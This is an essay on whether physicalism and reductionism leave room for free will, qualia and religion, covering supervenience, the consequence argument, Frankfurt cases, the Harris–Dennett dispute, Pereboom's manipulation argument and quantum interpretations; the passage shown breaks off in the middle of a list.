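# Whether physicalism and reductionism leave room for free will, qualia and religion

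## Physicalism, reductionism and the claim of compatibility

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, or that the physical facts determine everything else. Physicalists accept that there are mortgages, marriages and moods, but hold that the physical facts are enough for them to exist. For a mortgage, these include the ink on the contract, the entries in the bank's computers, and the brains of borrower and banker. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, brought the word "physicalism" into philosophy in the 1930s. The word "materialism" is much older. Many philosophers now use the two interchangeably, although physics includes things, such as gravitational force, that are not matter in the old sense of inert stuff that takes up space.

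Physicalism and reductionism seem to leave little room for free will, qualia or religion. If physical law governs every particle in a woman's brain, it is hard to see how she could have chosen otherwise, why tasting coffee should feel like anything to her, or what a soul or a God would do. Many philosophers, scientists and theologians reply that there is room for all of these. Whether they are right depends heavily on how the terms are defined, and several have more than one common meaning.

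### Supervenience, causal closure and determinism

Philosophers call this relation of "fixing" supervenience. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. David Lewis illustrated the idea with a picture printed in dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a blank at each point of a grid, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. The dependence does not hold in reverse, since two people could differ in some physical detail and still have the same thoughts.

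The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* uses this to define physicalism as true of a world if and only if every possible world that duplicates it physically duplicates it in all respects. This definition is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It is too strict because there could surely be a world with all our physics plus one extra experience that belongs to nobody and affects nothing. That world would be a physical duplicate of ours but not a full duplicate, and its possibility should not make physicalism false of our world. Frank Jackson fixes this by considering only minimal duplicates, which are worlds that copy the physical facts and add nothing more.

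The laxity matters more for religion. Some theists hold that God is non-physical and exists in every possible world. If so, even a minimal physical duplicate of our world contains God, the duplicates match, and physicalism comes out true in a universe with a non-physical God in it. Few people on either side would call that physicalism. One proposed fix adds a clause: nothing in the world has a property that is metaphysically distinct from its physical properties. An argument that reconciled God with physicalism by way of bare supervenience would be exploiting a hole in the definition. (What "physical" itself covers is a further dispute, and some philosophers stretch the word to take in experience.)

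Supervenience also does not explain why the dependence holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, the explanation might be the meanings of words, causal law, one thing constituting another, or identity.

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chance fixed by physical causes. If a ball breaks a window, for example, someone can trace the causes back from the ball to the arm, muscles, nerves and brain without needing a non-physical cause to fill a gap. This version of the principle does not rule out additional non-physical causes, but a stronger version does.

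Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If it is true, the spin of a coin in mid-air, the air, the table and everything else allow the coin to land only one way, and people call the outcome random only because they cannot calculate it. Indeterminism is the thesis that the present state and the laws allow more than one future.

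Closure and determinism are easily confused, but they are independent. An atom that decays by pure chance, at a rate set by physical conditions, violates determinism but not closure. Immaterial souls that moved neurons according to exceptionless laws would violate closure, but the world containing them could still be deterministic. Physicalism does not require determinism either. Showing that the future is open therefore does not show that anything nonphysical influences it.

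### Three things called reductionism

Reductionism, broadly, is the view that higher-level things and laws are nothing beyond lower-level ones and that the lower-level ones can in principle explain them. People have defended at least three different claims under that name, and physicalism entails only one of them.

One form of reductionism is a claim about translation. In Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 formulation, a theory reduces to another if it follows logically from the other plus "bridge laws", which connect the vocabulary of the two. Chemistry is the usual example. A physicist can replace "water molecule" with a description of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom sharing electrons in a certain way, without losing any of the meaning.

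Most things cannot be translated into the language of physics so easily. In *Reductionism's Demise*, the philosopher Donald Wacome (2004) gives the examples of genes and pizzas. Every gene that biologists know of is a stretch of DNA, but a gene is whatever plays a certain role in passing on information when cells reproduce, and in principle trained cats could play it. Similarly, no list of conditions in the language of quarks and electrons picks out all pizzas and only pizzas, because there are too many ways to be a pizza. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Dualism is the view that minds are something over and above the physical, and Wacome observes that nobody becomes a dualist about pizza. Each pizza is still a lot of quarks and electrons, suitably arranged, so the failure of translation does not undermine physicalism.

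Under type identity, a different claim, being in pain just is having a certain kind of brain event. Token identity is the much more modest claim that each particular pain is some particular physical event, though the next pain may be a physical event of quite another kind. Type identity entails supervenience, but supervenience does not entail type identity, again because of multiple realisability. If an octopus with a very different nervous system can feel pain, then pain is not identical to any kind of human brain event, even if the octopus is entirely physical. Wacome notes that type identity may still hold within a single species, with *human* pain identical to a kind of human brain state. A physicalist can accept or reject type identity.

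Giving up type identity does not rule out supervenience or the view that each particular sensation is a brain event. Wacome illustrates this with an experiment that the philosopher Nancey Murphy discusses. Two people each receive a small electric shock to the back. One expects ice and feels cold, while the other expects something hot and feels a burn. If the shock sets off the same kind of brain event in both, that kind of event is not identical to either kind of sensation. But the first person's feeling of cold may still be one particular brain event and the second person's feeling of heat another. Supervenience also still holds, because the two people had different expectations and so, for a physicalist, their brains differed elsewhere.

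Physicalism does not require even token identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. It is hard to find a physical object that *is* the court, though the physical facts may well settle that the court exists and what it has decided. Token identity also does not guarantee physicalism, because a physical event might have non-physical properties as well as physical ones.

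Physicalism does entail that there is nothing to a thing beyond its parts and their arrangement. The slogan "more than the sum of its parts" obscures this because it has a true reading and a contested one. If "sum" means the parts in a heap, the whole is more, since a heap of car parts is not a car and a bucket of neurons is not a mind. On the contested reading, the whole needs something beyond even its properly arranged parts. Nobody believes that a correctly assembled car needs something nonphysical added before its engine will run, and physicalists take the same view of people.

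In *Reductionism*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) puts the composition claim in terms of maps and territory. An engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747 has elements for airflow and lift but none for quarks. A model of every quark in the aircraft, if anyone could run it, would have no element for the wings, but an observer could work out the facts about the wings from it. Yudkowsky argues that the aircraft itself does not have separate quark and wing levels. On his account, physics has only the most basic level, and people use the others because they cannot compute with quarks: "The scale of a map is not a fact about the territory." For him, reductionism is disbelief in higher levels as extra things in nature.

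Readers of the essay soon objected that maps exist in minds, which are themselves higher-level things. If higher-level things exist only in somebody's map, the mapmaker seems to exist only in a map too. This is a good objection to the claim that there are no wings or minds. It is weaker against the claim Yudkowsky's argument needs, that wings and minds are arrangements of particles and add no causes beyond those of the particles. Readers also objected that something in the world must make higher-level maps work, since a description of an aircraft that ignores its quarks could have been useless but is in fact very good. That seems right, and a reductionist can agree, because the patterns in these maps are real features of how the particles behave. On this reading, Yudkowsky's thesis is the composition claim plus an explanation of why people find it hard to believe.

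Non-reductive physicalism is physicalism combined with the claim that mental kinds cannot be defined in, or translated into, physical terms. It usually gives up type identity too, but keeps composition. Wacome's main contention is that this achieves much less than its supporters hope. If Marvin is happy, any physicalist, reductive or not, thinks that the state of his brain settles that he is, and that earlier physical states and the laws of nature produced that brain state. So someone who knew the physics, and knew which mental states go with which brain states, could explain his happiness without translating mental terms into physical ones. Wacome is right that non-reductive physicalists have no ground for resisting this. But the explanation depends heavily on that second kind of knowledge, and philosophers dispute whether anyone could derive it from physics alone in the case of conscious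 experience.

### The three claims of compatibility

Three separate claims go under the thought that physicalism leaves room for what people value.

The claim about free will is that a person can choose freely, in a way that makes her responsible for what she does, even though she is wholly physical. The claim about qualia is that experience really has felt qualities, such as how red looks or how pain feels, and that physical facts determine them. The claim about religion is harder to state, because a non-physical God contradicts the thesis that everything is physical. Those who want to keep both physicalism and God have to modify one of them. Some restrict physicalism to human beings or to the created world, and others revise the idea of God. Murphy, Arthur Peacocke and Ian Barbour, who all write on science and Christian belief, reject an immaterial soul. They also reject reductionism, and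 expect this to protect human dignity and responsibility from the consequences of rejecting the soul.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives some idea of how many professional philosophers hold these positions. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. The figures include everyone who accepts a view or leans toward it.

| Question | Answers |
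|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2%, other 11.4% |
| God | Theism 18.9%, atheism 66.9%, other 14.0% |

Compatibilism is the view that free will and determinism can both be true. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that we have free will and that it requires indeterminism. The survey question closest to qualia, put to only some respondents, was whether there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, a special difficulty in explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. Of those who answered, 62.4% thought there is. Physicalism also had majority support, so a fair number of philosophers presumably accept both it and the hard problem.

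The answers are loosely correlated. Physicalism correlates negatively with theism (−0.52) and with libertarianism about free will (−0.43), and theism correlates positively with libertarianism (0.45). These correlations are large for opinion data, but even one of −0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in one answer unrelated to the other. Specialists in the philosophy of religion are an exception to the general atheism, with 78% endorsing theism against 17% of everyone else. The survey data don't establish whether studying the subject produces belief or belief draws people to the subject. Reweighting the sample for gender and specialisation shifted the figures for mind, free will and God by less than two points each. The wording of the question about the mind is a bigger concern. It was just "physicalism or nonphysicalism?", without a definition of either term, so 51.9% is the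 share of philosophers who accept the word "physicalism" in whatever sense each of them gives it.

### Equivocation and failure to deliver

One of the two standard complaints against the compatibility claims is that the argument equivocates. It uses a word in two senses, so the conclusion only seems to follow. Suppose a philosopher holds that talk of God is really talk of human ideals and aspirations. Physicalism has room for those, so the philosopher concludes that it has room for God. A traditional theist, Wacome remarks, will regard this as tantamount to atheism, because by "God" she means a supernatural person, and on this theory there isn't one.

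Not every new account of a thing is a cheat of this kind. When physicists found that heat is the motion of molecules, nobody concluded that there is no heat. Scientists did conclude that there is no phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists posited to explain burning. In Wacome's view, the difference depends on whether the new account leaves out a feature the thing had to have. If minds are immaterial by nature, physicalism implies that there are none; otherwise, it explains them. The argument then becomes one about which features are essential, and the parties often disagree just as much about that.

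Failure to deliver is a different fault. Here the words may keep their meanings throughout, but the premises establish something weaker than the conclusion. Wacome's target is an argument from non-reductive physicalism to free will, which runs roughly like this:

1. Kinds of mental state are not identical to kinds of physical state.
2. The laws of nature mention only physical kinds.
3. So no law of nature dictates that someone who wants to see an aardvark, and believes the zoo is the best place to see one, will choose to go to the zoo.
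4. So physical causes do not determine her choice.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow. The word "pencil" appears in no law of nature, but a pencil still falls when someone lets go of it, because each pencil is a physical object and the law of gravity covers physical objects. Likewise, if each choice is a particular physical event, then whatever causes that event causes the choice. Denying token identity as well does not help, because the choice does not escape physical law as long as mental facts supervene on the brain and the brain obeys that law.

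Wacome's reply works against people who think a choice is free only if prior causes do not determine it, but not against compatibilists, who do not rely on step 4.

We can therefore ask the same question of every argument that physicalism leaves room for something, which is whether the premises support the sense of the word that the conclusion requires. In the aardvark argument, the conclusion requires a choice that physical causes do not determine, but the premises support only a choice that no psychological law covers. Someone whose argument has this gap can look for another premise to close it, as those who appeal to quantum indeterminism do, or argue, as compatibilists do, that the weaker sense is the one worth caring about.

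## Free will defined so that determinism allows it

Suppose a woman orders coffee because she wants it, and would have ordered tea if her doctor had told her to give up coffee. Compatibilists say her choice can be free even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism would rule out free will, reply that in a deterministic world the distant past and the laws of nature already settled that she would order coffee. She controls neither the past nor the laws, so it is hard to see how she controls what follows from them.

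Philosophers call this reply the consequence argument, and it comes mainly from Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen defended its conclusion in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), and the most discussed version is in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*.

### The consequence argument

The argument uses an operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The box □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow → means "if … then". Two rules govern N:

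- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. No one has a choice about a logically necessary truth.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If no one has a choice about p, or about whether q is true if p is, then no one has a choice about q.

Van Inwagen supported beta with examples. For instance, if no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether its explosion would end all life on earth, then no one has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

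Let H describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that the woman ordered coffee. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* lays it out, the argument assumes determinism and runs as follows:

1. □((H & L) → P). This is determinism in symbols.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is a logical rearrangement of step 1.
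3. N(H → (L → P)), from step 2 by alpha.
4. NH. This is a premise, the fixity of the past.
5. N(L → P), from steps 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL. This is another premise, the fixity of the laws.
7. NP, from steps 5 and 6 by beta.

Since P could be any truth at all, no one has ever had a choice about anything.

Van Inwagen avoids the fallacy for which compatibilists used to dismiss arguments of this sort. The fallacy is to infer that her ordering coffee is *necessary* because the past and the laws entail it. That doesn't follow, because the past and the laws could have been different. Van Inwagen concludes only that no one had a choice about her order, and people plainly lack a choice about many things that could have been otherwise.

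The flaw was in beta. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that alpha and beta together imply a further rule, agglomeration, which lets us infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By alpha, we can put N in front of that truth, and applying beta twice then gives N(p & q).

An untossed coin provides a counterexample to agglomeration. Suppose that nobody tosses a fair coin, though somebody could have. The coin does not land heads, and no one had a choice about that, because no one can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, no one had a choice about its not landing tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since if they had tossed it, it would have landed one or the other. Nobody seriously doubts alpha, so beta must be rejected.

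Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the operator. He now calls a truth untouchable if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth *might* have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if anyone able to toss it had done so, it might have landed heads, so "it does not land heads" was never untouchable. Another repair keeps N but strengthens beta's second premise, so that Nq is inferred from Np and □(p → q). The argument then needs only the premise that no one has a choice about H and L taken together, which entail P if determinism is true.

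Van Inwagen has said that he is less confident of his revised rule than he once was of the original. Hausmann (2025) argues in *How to Make Beta Better* that van Inwagen should be more confident, because the revised rule follows from the standard logic of "if … would" statements. The core idea, which Hausmann takes from Alexander Pruss, is that if p would still be true whatever anyone did, and p entails q, then q would still be true whatever anyone did.

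If that is right, compatibilists have to either reject a premise or accept the conclusion and deny that it matters. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) sorts them by which option they take. Some deny that the past is fixed. On their view, the woman could have ordered tea, but if she had, the past would have been different all the way back. Others deny that the laws of nature are fixed. "Source compatibilists" can accept that no one could have done otherwise and still hold that people are responsible. According to the paper, several recent theories meant to avoid this choice, including Christian List's appeal to what is possible at the level of psychology, implicitly reject one of the two premises.

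### What "could have done otherwise" means

The oldest compatibilist definition would block the consequence argument. On G. E. Moore's conditional analysis of 1912, "she could have ordered tea" means that she would have ordered tea if she had chosen to. The argument's premises are then true, because nobody could have changed the distant past or the laws of nature by choosing to, but its conclusion is false, because she would have ordered tea if she had chosen to.

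In Keith Lehrer's counterexample from the 1960s, a man is offered a bowl of small red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to choose one. If he did choose one, he would take it, so the analysis implies that he could have taken one, but it seems clear that he couldn't. A defender can add the requirement that he was able to *choose* a sweet, but then that ability needs an analysis too. If it means that he would have chosen one had he wanted to, we can ask whether he could have wanted to, and so on.

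J. L. Austin also objected to the analysis of "he could have" as "he would have if he had tried". A golfer misses a very short putt and says that he could have holed it. Austin insisted that the golfer is talking about conditions exactly as they were, not about whether he would have holed it in different ones. Nor does the golfer mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try.

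The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks this last step is a mistake. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), he asks how the golfer would support his claim. The golfer might attempt ten similar putts and hole nine. The light, the grass and the golfer would differ a little each time, and the test depends on those differences because an ability has to persist when conditions vary. Replaying the identical situation would reveal nothing about his skill. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can go at 80, but not with the accelerator in exactly the same position.

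Dennett is right about how people test abilities, but this may not settle whether free will is compatible with determinism. People don't blame a car for going at 60 with the pedal in that position, and an incompatibilist will ask whether the driver could have pressed harder on that occasion. A good golfer keeps his general ability to putt while he is asleep, but he can't use it then. Blame seems to require more than a general ability, and compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what else it requires.

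### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis's 1981 reply to the consequence argument does not depend on any particular analysis of ability. He has just put his hand down on his desk, and he claims that he was able to raise it instead, although determinism is true. By the consequence argument, he seems committed to having an incredible power, because if he had raised his hand, either a contradiction would have been true, the distant past would have been different, or a law of nature would have been broken.

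Lewis accepts that a law would have been broken, and distinguishes two things this could mean:

- In the weak sense, he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken.
- In the strong sense, he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, his act would itself have been, or would have caused, a law-breaking event.

Throwing a stone faster than light would take the strong ability, which nobody has, but raising a hand takes only the weak one. On Lewis's theory, if he had raised his hand, the world would have departed very slightly from our actual laws shortly before he did so, and raising his hand would not have caused that departure.

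Pruss (2010) points out in *Lewis on what we can do* that this commits Lewis to denying a natural principle: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. There are independent reasons to doubt this principle. I can carry an umbrella tomorrow, and if I did, the forecast would have been for rain, but it does not follow that I can make the forecast be for rain.

Šuster applies this distinction to the argument in *Arguing about Free Will*. If having a choice about the laws requires only the weak ability, people do have such a choice, and the premise that the laws are fixed is false. If it requires the strong ability, the premises are true but the inference rule beta fails. Either way, Lewis can be a compatibilist without believing in magical powers.

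Lewis does not show that anyone has the weak ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people ordinarily think of themselves as able to do only what they can do *given* the past and the laws, and anyone who keeps that thought will remain an incompatibilist. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that his view of what laws are leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. Her remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities, which incompatibilists tend to reject, so the two sides still disagree about what "could" means.

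### Responsibility without alternatives

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Suppose that Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can control Jones's brain. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against the act, he will make Jones decide to do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

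Robert Kane and David Widerker objected that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, Frankfurt is assuming that something earlier determined it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently at the last moment. Frankfurt's defenders have built cases that remove the alternatives without a prior sign, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works. Even a successful case would show only that responsibility does not require alternatives, and determinism might threaten responsibility in some other way.

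The most developed account of what responsibility requires, for someone who follows Frankfurt, is that the process behind the act must be responsive to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that the process must belong to the agent, that it must let the agent recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and that there must be at least some good reason to act otherwise that would have moved the agent to do so. In Frankfurt's story, the relevant process is Jones's own deliberation, without Black's device, and it meets these conditions. The aversion to red sweets probably does not, because no ordinary reason would get the man to take one.

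It is hard to say how responsive the process must be. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process that would react to one sufficient reason is capable of reacting to any. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He would react to one reason, but few people would blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. The example raises a problem about where to draw the line between a phobia and a decision, but it does not show that no line exists.

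### "Thou Art Physics"

In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people are part of physics, so a future determined by physics can still depend on their decisions. He thinks people miss this because they picture "me" and "physics" as separate causes competing to produce the future, which would leave nothing for me to do if physics fully determined it. Nobody wonders whether a hand picks up a cup or the fingers, thumb and palm do, because anyone can see that the hand is made of them. We can't see in the same way that a decision is made of atoms. But if it is, he argues, physics determines the future partly through people weighing options, feeling tempted and making up their minds, without stray particles from outside overriding their decisions.

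He adds that choice and control require at least some determinism, because nobody can make and carry out a plan amid chaos. He calls this view "Requiredism".

The argument works well against fatalism, the idea that what happens will happen whatever anyone decides. But most incompatibilists aren't fatalists. They agree that decisions cause actions, and no premise of the consequence argument treats the person and physics as rivals. A woman who is wholly part of the physics may still have no choice about what she does if she has no choice about the past and the laws. One reader objected under the original post that the question was whether there is free will, not "me" against "physics". The argument also doesn't fully support requiredism, because planning needs a reliable world, and laws that merely make some outcomes very probable could provide that. Incompatibilists would then face the objection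 that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck.

### Does compatibilism change the subject?

Many critics think that compatibilists defend something real but wrongly call it free will. Immanuel Kant called this approach a "wretched subterfuge" in 1788, and compared the resulting freedom to that of a turnspit, which keeps turning by itself once someone has wound it up. William James called it a "quagmire of evasion" in 1884. James thought the issue was whether the future contains real alternatives, and that redefining "freedom" did not settle it.

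Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, makes the same charge in his 2012 book *Free Will*. He writes that compatibilism amounts to the creed that "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." He has also compared it to saying that Atlantis exists and is really Sicily. He accuses compatibilists of a "bait and switch" over the word "you", because people feel that they are the conscious part of their minds, but compatibilists count everything their brains do as theirs, conscious or not. Harris asks his listeners to think of any film and notice how titles come to mind. He argues that they do not choose which titles occur to them, and that if *The Wizard of Oz* didn't, they were not free to pick it.

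Dennett replies that Harris is only guessing about what most people mean by "free will", and cites a survey that suggests otherwise. Even if Harris were right, he argues, it would not matter much. People once thought the sun was a bright thing that goes round the earth, and when astronomers corrected them, nobody concluded that there was no sun. Dennett thinks we should care about the kinds of freedom worth wanting, such as the ability to see what is best and act on it, to resist temptation, and to learn from criticism. Normal adults have these abilities to a fair degree. Being the ultimate author of oneself is impossible, so lacking it is no loss. As for the films, Dennett says that Harris shrinks the self to a point that watches decisions arrive. A tennis player can't consciously control a return once the serve is on its way, but the stroke is still hers because her training shapes it.

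Dennett also calls Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name", because Harris thinks that voluntary and involuntary acts differ and that holding people responsible is often wise.

A post on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2026, *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* by a user named julius, helps to locate what is left in dispute. It separates two senses of "could have done otherwise":

- **Could₁:** the person could have done otherwise if her reasons or circumstances had been different.
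- **Could₂:** the person could have done otherwise even if the whole universe, down to every atom of her brain, had been in exactly the same state.

In a deterministic world, the woman at the café could have ordered tea only in the sense of could₁. If random quantum noise fixed her order and no reasoning could have changed it, she could have ordered tea only in the sense of could₂, which seems a strange sort of freedom. The post concludes that free will is could₁. Could₁ separates choosing orange juice on a plane from spilling it in a muscle spasm. A passenger who hears that the juice is poisoned will choose something else, but no warning will stop the spasm.

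Could₁ is close to the conditional analysis and has the same problem. The man with the red sweets could₁ have taken one, even though his aversion stopped him, because he would have taken one in circumstances where he had no aversion. The post's better idea is that a free act comes from deliberation that responds to reasons, which is roughly Fischer and Ravizza's condition.

Harris and julius agree that determinism is true, that no one is the ultimate author of herself, and that no one deserves to suffer as retribution. The post still lists ten points of disagreement, the most factual being whether conscious deliberation has any causal effect. Some readers replied that the whole dispute was about words, and one quoted Harris as saying that choices matter and that mental states are part of a causal framework. Julius conceded there was little disagreement about the physical world, but maintained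 that a way of talking that distinguishes choices from spasms explains more.

I think the readers are mostly right about Harris and julius, but compatibilists and incompatibilists in general disagree about more than words. They also disagree about what it takes to *deserve* blame. Julius came to see this as a weakness in his own case. In *Contra Myself on Free Will*, he imagines a woman who kills her children because she no longer wants them. She can have no more, she is no danger to anyone else, and only one police officer knows, so punishing her would deter nobody. If responsibility is only about preventing future harm, there is no reason to do anything to her, which he finds monstrous. He suggests that she deserves a response to what she did simply because her own deliberation produced it, but he isn't sure that this is enough, and the definition of could₁ doesn't settle whether it is.

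### The manipulation argument

Derk Pereboom argues that it is not enough. He agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require alternatives, but holds that it requires being the source of one's acts in a way that determinism rules out. In his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*, he describes four men called Plum. Each kills a woman called White for personal gain and meets the standard compatibilist conditions. He acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, and his reasoning would have responded to different reasons.

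1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and bring about the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and then left him alone.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes led him to reason this way.

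Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum does not deserve blame when he is under direct control. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make Plum deserve blame. He concludes that the ordinary Plum does not deserve blame either, and neither does anyone else in a deterministic world.

Harris uses a similar series. He begins with a man whose brain tumour makes him violent, then replaces the tumour with an abusive childhood or bad genes. Dennett can answer that a tumour may destroy a person's competence but a normal upbringing doesn't. Pereboom's series is harder to answer because every Plum keeps his competence. It is also awkward for julius, who says that a puppet is unfree when an outside controller bypasses its own decision-making, because the neuroscientists who programmed Plum at birth built his decision-making instead of bypassing it.

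Some compatibilists give a "soft-line" reply, meaning that they look for a relevant difference between the cases in the series. The first case is the most promising, because when someone else's equipment produces a man's reasoning moment by moment, he may not be acting from a process of his own. But this does not help with the Plum programmed at birth. Others point out that, unlike the ordinary Plum, the manipulated Plums are carrying out another agent's plans. Pereboom answers that readers would excuse Plum just as readily if a machine that nobody designed had produced the same effects by accident, which suggests that it doesn't matter whether another agent planned them.

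In his hard-line reply of 2008, Michael McKenna accepts that the cases do not differ in any way that matters, but he argues from the ordinary case back to the manipulated ones. The dispute is about whether an ordinary person in a deterministic world deserves blame, so nobody should begin by assuming that he doesn't. If the question is open for the ordinary Plum, it is open for the manipulated Plums as well. This reply stops Pereboom's argument from being a proof. But McKenna then has to treat it as a live possibility that a man deserves blame for a murder that neuroscientists arranged, and most people are surer that he doesn't than they are of any theory of free will.

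## Indeterminism and unpredictability in physics

The consequence argument is about what would follow if determinism were true. Whether determinism is true is largely a question for physics, and physicists have not settled it. Two of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, although many say that quantum mechanics refuted determinism about a century ago. Some scientists also argue that even classical physics, which describes billiard balls and planets, leaves the future open. Whether an open future would give anyone control over which future comes about is a separate question.

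### Three accounts of quantum randomness

Quantum mechanics describes a system, such as an atom, with a mathematical object called a wave function. In the textbook version of the theory, wave functions change in two ways. As long as nobody measures the system, its wave function changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. This equation is deterministic, because the wave function at one time fixes the wave function at all later times. When somebody measures the system, the wave function jumps at random to one that corresponds to a single definite result. Physicists call this jump collapse.

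Each possible result of a measurement has a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule the probability of that result is the square of the amplitude's size. If a particle has an amplitude of 0.6 for being on the left and 0.8 for being on the right, a detector will find it on the left 36% of the time and on the right 64% of the time. On the textbook account, even complete knowledge of the particle would not allow a better prediction.

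Textbook quantum mechanics does not explain what counts as a measurement, or why measurements should obey a different law from everything else. The physicist John Bell complained about restricting quantum mechanics to "piddling laboratory operations", since the same physics must have applied before there were any laboratories. Physicists have developed three main approaches that remove the special role of measurement, and these approaches differ on whether the world is deterministic.

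Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986 that wave functions collapse spontaneously at random moments, whether or not anyone observes them. A single particle's wave function hardly ever collapses, but the pointer on a dial contains so many particles that it settles into a definite position almost at once. If they are right, the basic laws of physics are indeterministic. Their theory slightly violates conservation of energy, and no experiment has detected the collapses.

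Louis de Broglie in the 1920s, and David Bohm in 1952, proposed that particles have exact positions at all times and that the wave function, which never collapses, guides their motion. The wave function and the particles each follow a deterministic law, so if a detector finds a particle on the left, the particle was always going to be there.

In Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory of 1957, the wave function never collapses and every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. A physicist who measures the particle has one successor who finds it on the left and another who finds it on the right. The laws allow only one future for the universe as a whole, but that future contains several for the physicist. Critics ask what a probability of 36% can mean if both results are certain to happen.

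### Why experiments leave determinism standing

Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, argue that quantum experiments give no reason to abandon determinism, because the de Broglie–Bohm theory predicts the same results as textbook quantum mechanics. The theory assumes that the particles' initial positions were distributed according to the Born rule. Its two laws of motion preserve that distribution over time, so a deterministic world looks exactly as random as textbook quantum mechanics predicts.

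In Bohmian mechanics, probability reflects ignorance, as it does with a tossed coin, but here better instruments would not reduce that ignorance. To learn more about a particle than the Born rule allows, an experimenter would need an instrument that was not already in statistical equilibrium with it, and everything in the universe is in that equilibrium. An imaginary being who knew the particles' positions without interacting with anything could predict every result, but nobody inside the universe can.

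In his essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson treats physical indeterminism as roughly as well settled as evolution. His main evidence is Bell's theorem of 1964, which he explains with a game. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. A referee gives each of them a random 0 or 1, and each replies with a 0 or 1. They win if their replies match, except when both received a 1, in which case they win if their replies differ. With only a plan made in advance, they can win at most 75% of the time. If they share a pair of suitably linked ("entangled") particles and base their replies on measurements of them, they can win about 85% of the time. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum predictions behind this, so the particles cannot simply be carrying instructions that fix the result of every possible measurement in advance.

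There are still ways to keep determinism. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, what Alice does to her particle can instantly affect Bob's, though neither can use this to send a message. In many-worlds, no measurement has a single result to explain. In superdeterminism, past conditions fixed both the particles and the referee's supposedly random numbers so that they would fit together. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft defends a version of superdeterminism, but Aaronson compares it to a God who plants fossils to fool palaeontologists.

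He also dismisses the determinism of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, because it puts all the randomness at the beginning of time and makes no difference to what anyone can predict. That is a fair objection to its scientific usefulness. But the consequence argument needs only determinism, and a de Broglie–Bohm world is deterministic whether or not anyone can predict its future. The data are therefore compatible with both indeterminism and some unattractive alternatives. The theory's instantaneous influence between distant particles is hard to reconcile with relativity, which many physicists regard as a good reason to reject it, though not as an experimental refutation.

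### The case for an indefinite present

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, go much further. They argue that determinism is false at every scale, so philosophers should stop organising the subject around whether it is compatible with free will. They reject three views:

- Universal determinism, which is simply determinism about the whole universe.
- Classical determinism, on which atoms behave randomly but brains and other large objects do not.
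- "Determinism-plus-randomness", on which large objects behave deterministically except when an occasional quantum event disturbs them.

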